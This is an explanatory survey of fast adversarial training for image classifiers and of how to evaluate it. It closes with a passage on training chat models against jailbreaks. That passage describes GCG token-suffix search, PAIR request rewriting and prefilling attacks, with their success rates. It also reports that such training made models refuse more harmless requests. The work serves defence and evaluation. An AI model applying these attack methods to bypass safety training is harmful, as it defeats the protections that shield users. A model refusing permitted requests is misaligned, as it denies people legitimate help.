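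Training on the stronger random-step attack did not solve the problem. On the MNIST data set of handwritten digits, it gave more than 90% accuracy under that attack but 18.0% under PGD-20.

*Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) proposes tracking a simple ratio during training, the loss on attacked images divided by the loss on the same images before the attack. A ratio below 1 means that the attack makes the images easier to classify, as in the example above, where FGSM gives 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. In single-step training on MNIST, the ratio rose at first, then fell below 1 after about 2,000 weight updates. In multi-step training, it rose and levelled off. If the mini-batches held 128 images, 2,000 updates would be a little over four passes over the data, so one epoch would have ended before the failure.

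### Attacks adapted to the defence

Masking can also come from the design of a defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets the defenders had chosen.

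They adapted the attack to the way each defence hid its gradients:

- Some defences process the image with a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs this step normally in the forward pass but treats it in the backward pass as if it had left the image unchanged.
- Others transform the image at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Others run the image through a long optimisation loop, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in different variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

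Accuracy fell to 0–9% for the six defences and to 55% for the seventh. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy.

Plain adversarial training adds no rounding or random step to the network that an attacker would have to work around, so adapting the attack mostly means choosing a suitable loss, step size and starting point. AutoAttack automates much of this.

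### The four parts of AutoAttack

The first part is Auto-PGD, which takes 100 steps and adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with a step size of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled. It catches weaknesses that ordinary PGD misses when its step size is badly chosen.

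This part uses cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, whose gradient can become zero when the network's scores are far apart. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The network's confidence in that class is 84%. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which class the network picks, but it brings the confidence so close to 100% that a computer rounds it to exactly 100%, and the gradient becomes zero.

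The second part therefore runs Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. (Logits are the scores before conversion to probabilities.)

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −2/3 both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes, one at a time. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy version and 41.16% under this one.

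The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label, rather than the most damaging change within the budget. It approximates the boundary between two classes as flat and moves towards it. It still needs gradients, but it can succeed where attacks that maximise a loss fail.

Square Attack, the last part, needs no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image, checks the network's scores, and keeps the changes that help the attack, using up to 5,000 queries per image. It is most clearly useful against k-winners-take-all, a defence whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes. The defence's reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. FAB failed on every image, and the better Auto-PGD version left 32.34% accuracy, but Square Attack left only 20.44%. With more queries and ten restarts, Square Attack left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

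AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four of its attacks, so it can still find a weakness that one of them misses. On a single network, the cross-entropy version of APGD fell short of the best attack by as much as 89 points, Square Attack by 70, and FAB by 59. The DLR version of APGD was always within 12 points of the best attack.

AutoAttack remains the standard test, and RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robustness, still uses it, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). But Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench lists the best known accuracy beside each AutoAttack score because other attacks sometimes lower accuracy further. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, calls the state of reliable evaluation "contested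 and evolving". One of its examples is defences that clean images with a generative model, where faulty gradients have inflated robustness scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. These objections concern the attack's realism, but a low AutoAttack score is still valid because the altered images stay within the perturbation budget.

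### Fast-training results under stronger tests

Croce and Hein retested 49 networks and got a lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one. These are the results for PGD training and four fast methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training method | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.0 |
| Random-start FGSM | 46.06% | 43.21% | 2.9 |
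| YOPO | 47.98% | 44.83% | 3.2 |
| Free training | 46.19% | 41.47% | 4.7 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% | 40.0 |

Random-start FGSM and YOPO lost about as much accuracy under stronger attacks as PGD training did, so most of their robustness was real. Bilateral adversarial training, a fast method from 2019, was far worse than the others, although it had seemed far better. Its accuracy was 69.62% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but only 29.10% under FAB.

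More recent fast methods also look better under PGD than under AutoAttack. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the gap between PGD-50 and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 3.7 points for PGD training with weight averaging, 5.3 for N-FGSM and 6.0 for LIET. This is enough to reverse a ranking. LIET beat PGD with weight averaging by 1.8 points under PGD-50 and trailed it by 0.5 under AutoAttack. For Kim and colleagues' method, which chooses a perturbation size for each image, the gap was 13.1 points. (ELLE's was larger still, but probably because one run failed.)

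*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a similar gap for its own single-step method, which scored 51.31% under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack with a wide network trained on CIFAR-10. The method beat N-FGSM by only 0.8 points under AutoAttack.

### Steps and restarts

Switching to a different attack can reveal more hidden weakness than adding steps to the same one. Going from 10 PGD steps to 50 lowered the measured accuracy of Kim and colleagues' method by 0.9 points, and switching to AutoAttack lowered it by another 13.1. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually stops rising after a few steps of ordinary PGD, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. In their comparison, changing the loss mattered more than tuning the step size. Averaged over the networks they tested, the best PGD with a fixed step size left 54.84% accuracy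 with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the DLR loss, while letting Auto-PGD choose the step size with cross-entropy left 54.00%.

Testing with very few attack steps is risky, though. Wong and colleagues used a five-step PGD attack on a single mini-batch to detect collapses during training, but Pan later found that accuracy under a three-step attack can rise during a collapse.

Extra restarts usually add little if the gradients are sound. On an FGSM-trained ImageNet network at 4/255, Wong and colleagues measured 30.28% accuracy under attack with one random start and 30.18% with ten. The starting point matters more when a network's gradients are masked. Liu and colleagues tested ATDA, a single-step method meant to make the network treat clean and attacked images alike. In one MNIST setting, its accuracy was 98.03% under FGSM, 19.91% under a 30-step attack that started from the original image,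 and 1.23% when the same attack started from a random point.

### Exact verification on handwritten digits

Surviving an attack never proves that a network is robust. To prove robustness, Wong and colleagues used the exact method mentioned earlier on small networks with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units. They trained these networks on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and verified them at 0.1.

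The method, mixed-integer linear programming, uses the fact that each hidden unit is either on, passing its value through, or off, giving zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear, and a solver can determine exactly whether any permitted change to the image gives a wrong class the highest score. If the solver rules out an error for every combination of states that the budget allows, the network is provably robust on that image.

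| Training | PGD attack, 0.1 | Verified, 0.1 | PGD attack, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |
| PGD | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |

This is the strongest evidence that short training can produce real robustness. At 0.1, the PGD attack overestimated both networks' robustness by less than a percentage point.

The proof doesn't extend to larger budgets because the number of on/off combinations grows too fast. In the earlier interval bounds example, the unit had a range of −0.1 to 0.9, so it could be on or off, and a solver would have to consider both states. With half the budget, its range would be 0.15 to 0.65, and it would always be on. Each unit that could be in either state can double the number of combinations, and larger networks have more such units. Wong and colleagues could not finish the calculation at a budget of 0.3, or for networks trained on larger data sets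 than MNIST.

Nor can one assume that the close match at 0.1 holds at 0.3. Croce and Hein tested an FGSM-trained MNIST network from Wong and colleagues at that budget, and it scored 82.93% under AutoAttack, almost six points below the published figure. Square Attack alone cut it to 83.07%. The original PGD-trained MNIST network lost only about one point, from 89.62% to 88.50%. (The FGSM network's clean accuracy was 98.50%, not the 99.20% in the verification experiment, so it may not be the same network.)

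Robustness at 0.3 can be proven for networks designed to be easy to verify. One such network had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and scored 93.96% under AutoAttack, so a stronger attack could lower its accuracy by at most another 0.64 percentage points.

### A test sequence for a briefly trained network

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises an influential 2019 checklist for robustness tests. The checklist's advice is to adapt the attacks to the defence, use several different kinds, and check that they have converged. The sequence of tests below applies this advice to networks trained for one or a few epochs. Several of them come from the warning signs of masking that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed.

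1. Measure accuracy on clean images, under FGSM, and under PGD-50 with ten restarts. High accuracy under FGSM with almost none under PGD-50 indicates catastrophic overfitting. If PGD-50 does less damage than FGSM, the multi-step attack is getting stuck.

2. Run AutoAttack and record each part's result. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, most methods scored two to six points lower than under PGD-50. A drop of more than ten points suggests masking. If the DLR version does far more damage than the cross-entropy version, the scale of the network's outputs is probably hiding the weakness.

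3. Transfer attacks from other networks, including an ordinary one and one trained with PGD. If they do more damage than attacks computed on the network itself, its own gradients are misleading.

4. Run Square Attack separately, with more queries than AutoAttack allows. If it beats the gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10, masking is likely. The random-start FGSM network showed the healthy order, with 53.32% under Square Attack and 45.90% under Auto-PGD. On MNIST the sign is less reliable, because Square Attack was the best or joint best attack on all nine networks that Croce and Hein tested there, including PGD-trained ones.

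5. Enlarge ε until accuracy reaches zero. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so the network can no longer tell the classes apart. If accuracy levels off well above zero, or rises with the budget, the attack is failing and its results at 8/255 are also suspect.

6. Repeat the training with different random seeds. A failure in some runs means that the recipe is unreliable, even if the best network is sound. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that, with identical settings on CIFAR-100, some seeds gave much higher accuracy under PGD-10 than under AutoAttack. Three runs are too few to rule this out. If a recipe fails one time in ten, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time.

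7. Train for longer, and with a lower learning rate. If robustness then disappears, the short schedule was ending before the failure, and the recipe itself doesn't prevent it. With its original learning rate, ATDA scored 54.75% on MNIST under the 30-step attack from a random start. At a lower rate, it fell to the 1.23% that Liu and colleagues reported. Croce and Hein had found nothing wrong with an ATDA network for CIFAR-10, which lost only 1.6 points under AutoAttack at 4/255. A network that passes the first five tests may still be robust even if its recipe fails this one.

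These tests take much more computation than single-epoch training does. An image that survives all of AutoAttack goes through at least 1,900 gradient steps as well as the 5,000 queries. If 4,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images survive, they require at least 7.6 million gradient steps, while one epoch of FGSM training takes 100,000 forward-and-backward passes. Testing on about 1,000 images takes a tenth of the computation but leaves a margin of error of about three points. That margin is small enough for detecting a collapse, but too large for ranking two methods that differ by half a point.

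## What is given up besides training time?

A network that passes all of these tests may still misclassify more unaltered images than an ordinary network does. Part of this loss of accuracy comes from making the network robust, however long the training takes, and part comes from the short training. The two are hard to separate because studies that shorten the training usually also change the attack or the network.

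### Why robustness can lower clean accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each equal to ηy plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

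With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, one weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all of them shrinks the noise to 0.01, so the average has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, so its sign is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same change barely affects the strong feature, whose values are 1 and −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore scores 95% with or without the attack.

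Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this task a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 99% clean accuracy the limit is 19%, and at 96% it is 76%. The limit arises because the strong feature has the wrong sign on 5% of clean inputs. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs can get at most a fifth of these exceptions wrong, so it must classify the rest by the weak features. After the attack, an input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an exception from the other class, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of such inputs right. They make up 95% of all inputs, which gives the 19% limit. More data would not help, since the limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the true distribution.

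Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on real images lowered clean accuracy when they used the full training sets, but raised it when they used only a few images, most clearly on handwritten digits.

### Two kinds of error

The TRADES method comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who split a network's errors under attack into two parts:

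$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary, because they lie within ε of it. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-7 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20, so its natural error was 12.7% and its measured boundary error was 41.5%.

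Reducing one part can increase the other. In an extreme example, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

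TRADES trains on a loss with one term for each part:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The second term penalises any difference between the outputs for the clean and attacked images, and the weight 1/λ sets how much that matters. Zhang and colleagues varied this weight in 100-epoch runs with a small residual network on CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8/255:

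| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight rises, each further gain in robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gained about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 1 to 5 gained only about one. On handwritten digits, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point. These were long runs with a ten-step attack, so the trade-off applies to adversarial training in general.

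### Is the trade-off inevitable?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that making a model robust need not reduce its accuracy, at least for standard image data sets. They searched the CIFAR-10 training set for the most similar pair of images from different classes. Even in that pair, some colour value differed by 0.212, or about 54 on the scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who can change each colour value by at most 8 can't make the two images match, even by altering both.

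They then prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are this far apart. This classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest class. Suppose an image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 54 from any other. After a change of 8, it is at most 8 from its own class and at least 46 from the others, so the answer stays the same. The proof does not apply to the example from Tsipras and colleagues because the noisy classes in that example overlap.

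However, the proof requires distances to every image in a class, including images nobody has collected. A network has only the training set, and a new photograph of a cat may be far from every cat in it. Ambiguous images may also exist in the gaps between the images in a data set. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about a tenth of attacked images no longer fitted their labels, which suggests a small part of the trade-off is real at 8/255.

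Yang and colleagues attribute most of the observed trade-off to training methods that generalise poorly. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES raised both clean and robust accuracy on test images. Later results with more data support their explanation. The record CIFAR-10 network, trained mostly on synthetic images, comes within about 1.5 percentage points of an ordinary network's clean accuracy, but that run took 500 million examples. The trade-off remains for anyone training briefly on 50,000 images, whether or not it is inevitable in principle.

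### The extra cost of a short schedule

To isolate the cost of haste, one should compare networks that are equally robust. Wong and colleagues provide several such pairs:

| Data and budget | Training | Passes over the data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Random-start FGSM | 15 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12 hours |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Free, m = 4 | 23 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52 hours |
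| ImageNet, 4/255 | Random-start FGSM | 15 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12 hours |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Free, m = 4 | 23 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Random-start FGSM | 30 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Free, m = 8, short | 12 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Free, m = 8, original | about 26 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 minutes |

On ImageNet at 2/255, the faster run had the same robustness but 3.5 points less clean accuracy. At 4/255, it lost five points of clean accuracy and about one point of robustness. Jeddi and colleagues list 76% clean accuracy for an ordinary network of this type and 68% for one trained with PGD for about 280 hours. By that measure, making the network robust at 2/255 lowers clean accuracy by about eight points, and using the fastest method lowers it by another seven.

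The second loss can't be attributed entirely to the schedule, because the FGSM runs also used a different attack, smaller images in the early epochs and lower numerical precision. (Lower precision alone would have cut the time for free training from 52 hours to 39.) Small details matter too. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the fast ImageNet schedule at 2/255, plain FGSM reached 61.7% clean accuracy and random-start FGSM 59.3%, a difference of 2.4 points. With single runs, a gap of 3.5 points is not much larger.

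One experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the schedule. When Wong and colleagues ran free training on the fast ImageNet schedule at 4/255, for five or ten passes, it lost robustness and its clean accuracy fell from 60.42% to 49.87%. (The paper gives the same clean accuracy for both runs, so one of the two figures is probably a copying error.) FGSM training reached 55.45% clean accuracy on this schedule, with about the same computation as the ten-pass run. This suggests that the short schedule lowered clean accuracy more than the one-step attack did. But Wong and colleagues had tuned the schedule for FGSM, and they warn that free training might recover with more epochs.

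Free training loses a similar 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, though the original run used a wider network and a weaker test. The N-FGSM comparison is the best controlled because only the schedule changed. Its 30-epoch network was within half a point of the long schedule's best checkpoint on both clean and robust accuracy. A moderately short schedule can therefore lose almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 if it suits the method.

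This comparison excludes single-epoch training on CIFAR-10 because it doesn't reach 45% robust accuracy. Low clean accuracy is probably part of the reason. An image misclassified without an attack also counts as an error under attack, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

### When high clean accuracy is a warning sign

Because robustness normally costs clean accuracy, a single-step network that seems to have avoided the cost may have collapsed and gone back to relying on fragile features. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results on SVHN, the house-number data set, make the pattern easy to see. Each figure for adversarial training is an average over five 15-epoch runs, tested with a 50-step PGD attack:

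| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 12/255 | Robust, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 95.38% | 0.00% | 94.70% | 0.00% |
| PGD-2 | 92.68% | 47.28% | 92.74% | 14.30% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 92.36% | 42.08% | 88.54% | 24.04% |
| PGD-10 | 91.92% | 52.08% | 84.52% | 38.32% |

A network trained without adversarial examples reached 96.00% accuracy on clean images. At a perturbation budget of 12/255, training with random-start FGSM came within 1.3 points of that, while training with PGD-10 lost more than 11 points. PGD-2 training also gave suspiciously high clean accuracy at this budget, and its robustness varied by 13 points between runs, so some of those runs had probably collapsed.

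If a single-step network's clean accuracy is several points higher than that of a PGD-trained network at the same perturbation budget, it needs testing with a strong attack before anyone relies on it. A network without this gap may still have collapsed, because collapsed networks can also do badly on clean images. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 36.6% clean accuracy for the random-start FGSM network that collapsed, and 51.5% for the plain FGSM network that did not.

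Stopping training just before a collapse preserves some robustness but lowers clean accuracy. The two FGSM runs on CIFAR-10 that Wong and colleagues stopped early had only 71.14% and 70.93% clean accuracy, about 13 points below their best completed run, probably because the learning rate had not yet fallen.

### Larger perturbation budgets

Doubling the perturbation budget hurts every kind of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, PGD-10 training lost about 22 points of clean accuracy and 17 points of robust accuracy when the budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255.

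Using fewer attack steps lowers robust accuracy further, and the loss grows with the perturbation budget. FGSM with GradAlign trailed PGD-10 by 2.5 points of robust accuracy at 8/255 and by 4.4 at 16/255. On SVHN, the gap was 10 points at 8/255 and 14 at 12/255. Both methods trained for the same number of epochs, so these gaps come from the attack, not the schedule.

Stronger attacks lower the single-step scores further. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack cut the accuracy of FGSM with GradAlign by three points at 8/255 and by eight points at 16/255, to 20.56%. At large perturbations, accuracy can also be close to that of guessing. On SVHN at 12/255, all five networks from free training predicted the same class for every image, which gave 18.50% accuracy with or without an attack. FGSM with GradAlign scored 24.04%, only 5.5 points higher.

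The one-step networks that Goodwin and colleagues trained against Euclidean perturbations fell behind seven-step networks as attacks grew beyond the budget used in training, both on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet. All of these networks trained for 150 epochs, so this gap also comes from using fewer steps rather than fewer epochs.

### Other kinds of attack

Training at 8/255 prepares a network for small changes to every colour value, but an attacker may instead make large changes to a few. A common Euclidean (ℓ2) budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with brightness running from 0 to 1. This is less than the 1.74 length of a full 8/255 change to all 3,072 values, but it lets an attacker change ten values by 40/255 each, five times the limit used in training. An ℓ1 budget restricts the sum of all the changes, and the usual figure of 24 allows 24 values to go from black to full brightness. A sparse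 (ℓ0) attack may change a few pixels in any way. Training at 8/255 never includes changes this large, however many epochs it lasts.

A separate question is whether robustness transfers less well to these attacks after a short run than after a long one. Answering it would require training two networks at 8/255, one briefly and one at length, and testing both against these attacks. The closest experiments used networks trained on the same type of attack they were later tested on, so they measure how well fast training works for other attacks, not how well its robustness transfers.

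Training with fewer attack steps reduced robustness far more than usual when the attacks were sparse. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks and tested them with a set of strong attacks that change up to 20 pixels. Robust accuracy was 36.2% after training with a 20-step attack and 0.0% after training with a one-step attack. The one-step network correctly classified 77.5% of clean images but 90.4% of images altered by its own training attack, so that attack was making the images easier to classify.

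Sparse attacks are difficult because they require choosing which pixels to change, and a single step is a poor way to choose them. Making the changes smaller did not expose the weakness, and neither a random start nor GradAlign solved the problem.

Zhong and colleagues combined three remedies: the TRADES loss, random noise as in N-FGSM, and soft labels, which spread some of the target probability over other classes. This raised the robust accuracy of one-step training to 63.0% in 50 minutes. Twenty-step training with the same additions reached 65.5% in over five hours. Clean accuracy was almost equal, at 82.5% for one-step training and 82.2% for 20-step training. However, 20-step training with the TRADES loss alone had 89.8% clean accuracy, about seven points higher than the one-step network, and 61.7% robust accuracy, about one point lower.

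These runs lasted 100 epochs, and the remedy would not carry over fully to single-epoch training. Its soft labels come from a running average of the network's earlier predictions for each image, and the first epoch has no earlier predictions to average. Without the soft labels, the best one-step version reached 55.9%.

Goodwin and colleagues' Euclidean experiments were more encouraging, and one side benefit of adversarial training also remained. Tsipras and colleagues had found that the gradients of robust networks highlight parts of an image that a person would consider important. Goodwin and colleagues inspected their one-step networks visually and saw similarly recognisable features.

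### Differences between classes

An average robust accuracy of 45% could mean 45% for every class, or 60% for half the classes and 30% for the rest. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that CIFAR-10 networks are much more vulnerable on cats than on other classes, although every class has the same number of training images. According to *GF-Score* (2026), that work showed that robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 percentage points between classes. An attacker who can choose the target would pick the weakest class, and Benz and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose weakest class is "human".

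Ordinary networks do better on some classes than on others, and adversarial training tends to widen the gaps. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) compares the two hardest CIFAR-10 classes, dogs and cats, with the two easiest, cars and ships. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy more on the hard classes and improved their robustness less. Later methods try to correct this by giving some classes more weight or adjusting the attack strength for each class.

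This evidence concerns adversarial training in general and doesn't settle whether fewer epochs or fewer steps widen the gaps. Checking a fast-trained network for these gaps requires more test images than many papers use. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, for example, measured robust accuracy on 1,000 random images. On CIFAR-10 that is about 100 images per class, which gives a margin of error of about ten points per class. The full test set has 1,000 images per class, which reduces the margin to about three points.

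## Does brief adversarial training protect language models?

FARE's robust image encoders protect a vision-language model only from attacks through images, not through text. Adversarial training against text attacks usually fine-tunes a finished chat model for a few hundred weight updates. This makes the model much harder to manipulate with attacks like those used in training. In broader tests in 2025 and 2026, attacks still succeeded against most of these models, and nearly all of the models refused more harmless requests than before this training.

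### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An attacker can raise a colour value in an image by 3%, but can change text only by swapping tokens or adding new ones. With 32,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add a sequence of 20 to a request, and a gradient step can't move directly from one sequence to another.

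The attacker's goal differs too. Most attackers want a harmful answer, in any wording, that the model would normally refuse to give. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets such an answer. Another model usually judges the answers, and the measured rate depends on which judge is used. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of 19.7% and 59.6% for the same attack on an undefended model, scored by two different judges.

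The main training methods all minimise some version of this loss:

$$-\log p(\text{refusal}\mid \tilde{x})\;+\;\log p(\text{harmful answer}\mid \tilde{x})\;-\;\log p(\text{good answer}\mid x')$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a harmful request after the attack and $x'$ is an ordinary request. The first two terms train the model to refuse, and the third keeps it useful. Without something like the third term, the model can reach a low loss by refusing everything.

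### R2D2: training on searched text

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, introduced R2D2, a method that trains on real text. Its attack, GCG, searches for tokens to add to a request. One search takes about 20 minutes on a model with 7 billion weights, far too long to repeat for every training example. R2D2 therefore uses an idea from free training and keeps its attacks from one update to the next. It stores 180 attacked requests, draws eight for each weight update, and improves each with five search steps. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the collection to keep it varied.

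R2D2 training took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The GCG attack then succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The gains were smaller against attacks that work differently from GCG. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, the model got 6.0, while a comparable model without R2D2 got 6.5.

### Perturbing embeddings

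Before a language model processes a token, it converts it into an embedding, whose numbers can change by small amounts. PGD therefore works on embeddings almost as it does on pixels. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this in a method called CAT:

1. Convert a harmful request into embeddings.
2. Compute how the probability of a chosen harmful answer depends on each number.
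3. Move the embeddings a small step in the direction that makes this answer more likely, keeping each token's total change within ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Update the weights with the loss above, using seven ordinary chat examples for every harmful request.

They set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, though an appendix lists 30% for the two smallest models. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real text, so it was unclear whether the training would help against real prompts. A variant called CAPO uses no chat examples and instead penalises the model for moving too far from its original answers.

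CAT training lasted two to five epochs and CAPO training lasted 20. But the sets of harmful requests are small, so five epochs of CAT take only 780 weight updates, as many as two epochs on CIFAR-10.

The table gives results on 40 harmful requests before and after training. PAIR is an attack that rewrites the whole request. The last column is the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

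| Model and method | GCG success | PAIR success | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% to 5% | 87.5% to 10% | 7.28 to 5.51 | 100% to 99% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% to 17.5% | 90% to 77.5% | 6.74 to 5.81 | 100% to 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% to 5% | 40% to 40% | 8.14 to 7.39 | 97.5% to 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% to 0% | 40% to 0% | 8.14 to 7.53 | 97.5% to 90% |
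| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 75% to 0% | 87.5% to 60% | 7.28 to 5.74 | 100% to 42.5% |

Robustness to perturbed embeddings carries over to text attacks, though unevenly. CAT greatly reduced GCG's success rate on every model but hardly affected PAIR's on Mistral and Phi-3. The perturbations are essential to the method, since the same fine-tuning without them changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, or one request in 40.

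### How much computation it saves

Xhonneux and colleagues count forward and backward passes separately. By their count, R2D2 needs 2,570 passes to update the model on one attacked request, while CAT needs 20. The full training takes 166 million passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. Their headline figure of 299 times less computation compares CAPO with R2D2. By the same totals, CAT uses about 700 times less computation than R2D2.

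These ratios probably exaggerate the saving. They assume 2,000 updates with 32 attacked requests each, as in R2D2's published code, but *HarmBench* describes 500 updates with eight requests each. With the *HarmBench* settings, R2D2 would need about 10 million passes, or 44 times as many as CAT. Measured times suggest an even smaller saving. *MixAT* (2025) lists 6 hours 40 minutes on two A100s for CAT, or about 13 processor-hours, which is about a tenth of R2D2's 128.

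### Perturbing internal activations

Sheshadri and colleagues moved the attack deeper into the model. Each layer of a language model passes on a set of numbers, called activations, which represent the text more abstractly than the embeddings do. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the attack changes these activations:

1. Run a harmful request through the model.
2. Add a perturbation to the activations at several layers, in the experiments layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, but only at the positions of the request and not of the answer.
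3. Use PGD to adjust all the perturbations together, so that the harmful answer becomes more likely and the refusal less likely. Each layer has its own limit.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed and update the weights so that the model refuses anyway.
5. Train on ordinary requests without any attack, to preserve the model's other abilities.

Their full method also perturbs the embeddings. It needed nine times as many passes as ordinary refusal training, which uses the same loss without an attack, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. R2D2 also used about 36 times as many processor-hours as the full method. The LAT runs in *MixAT* lasted 100 updates, or about an hour and a half on one H200 processor.

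The results are for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

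Refusal training alone produced much of the improvement here, unlike in the CAPO experiments. LAT did better than refusal training alone against all three attacks but lowered the knowledge score by about 2.5 points. Sheshadri and colleagues still found ways to manipulate the model by hand, and they warn that LAT is hard to tune.

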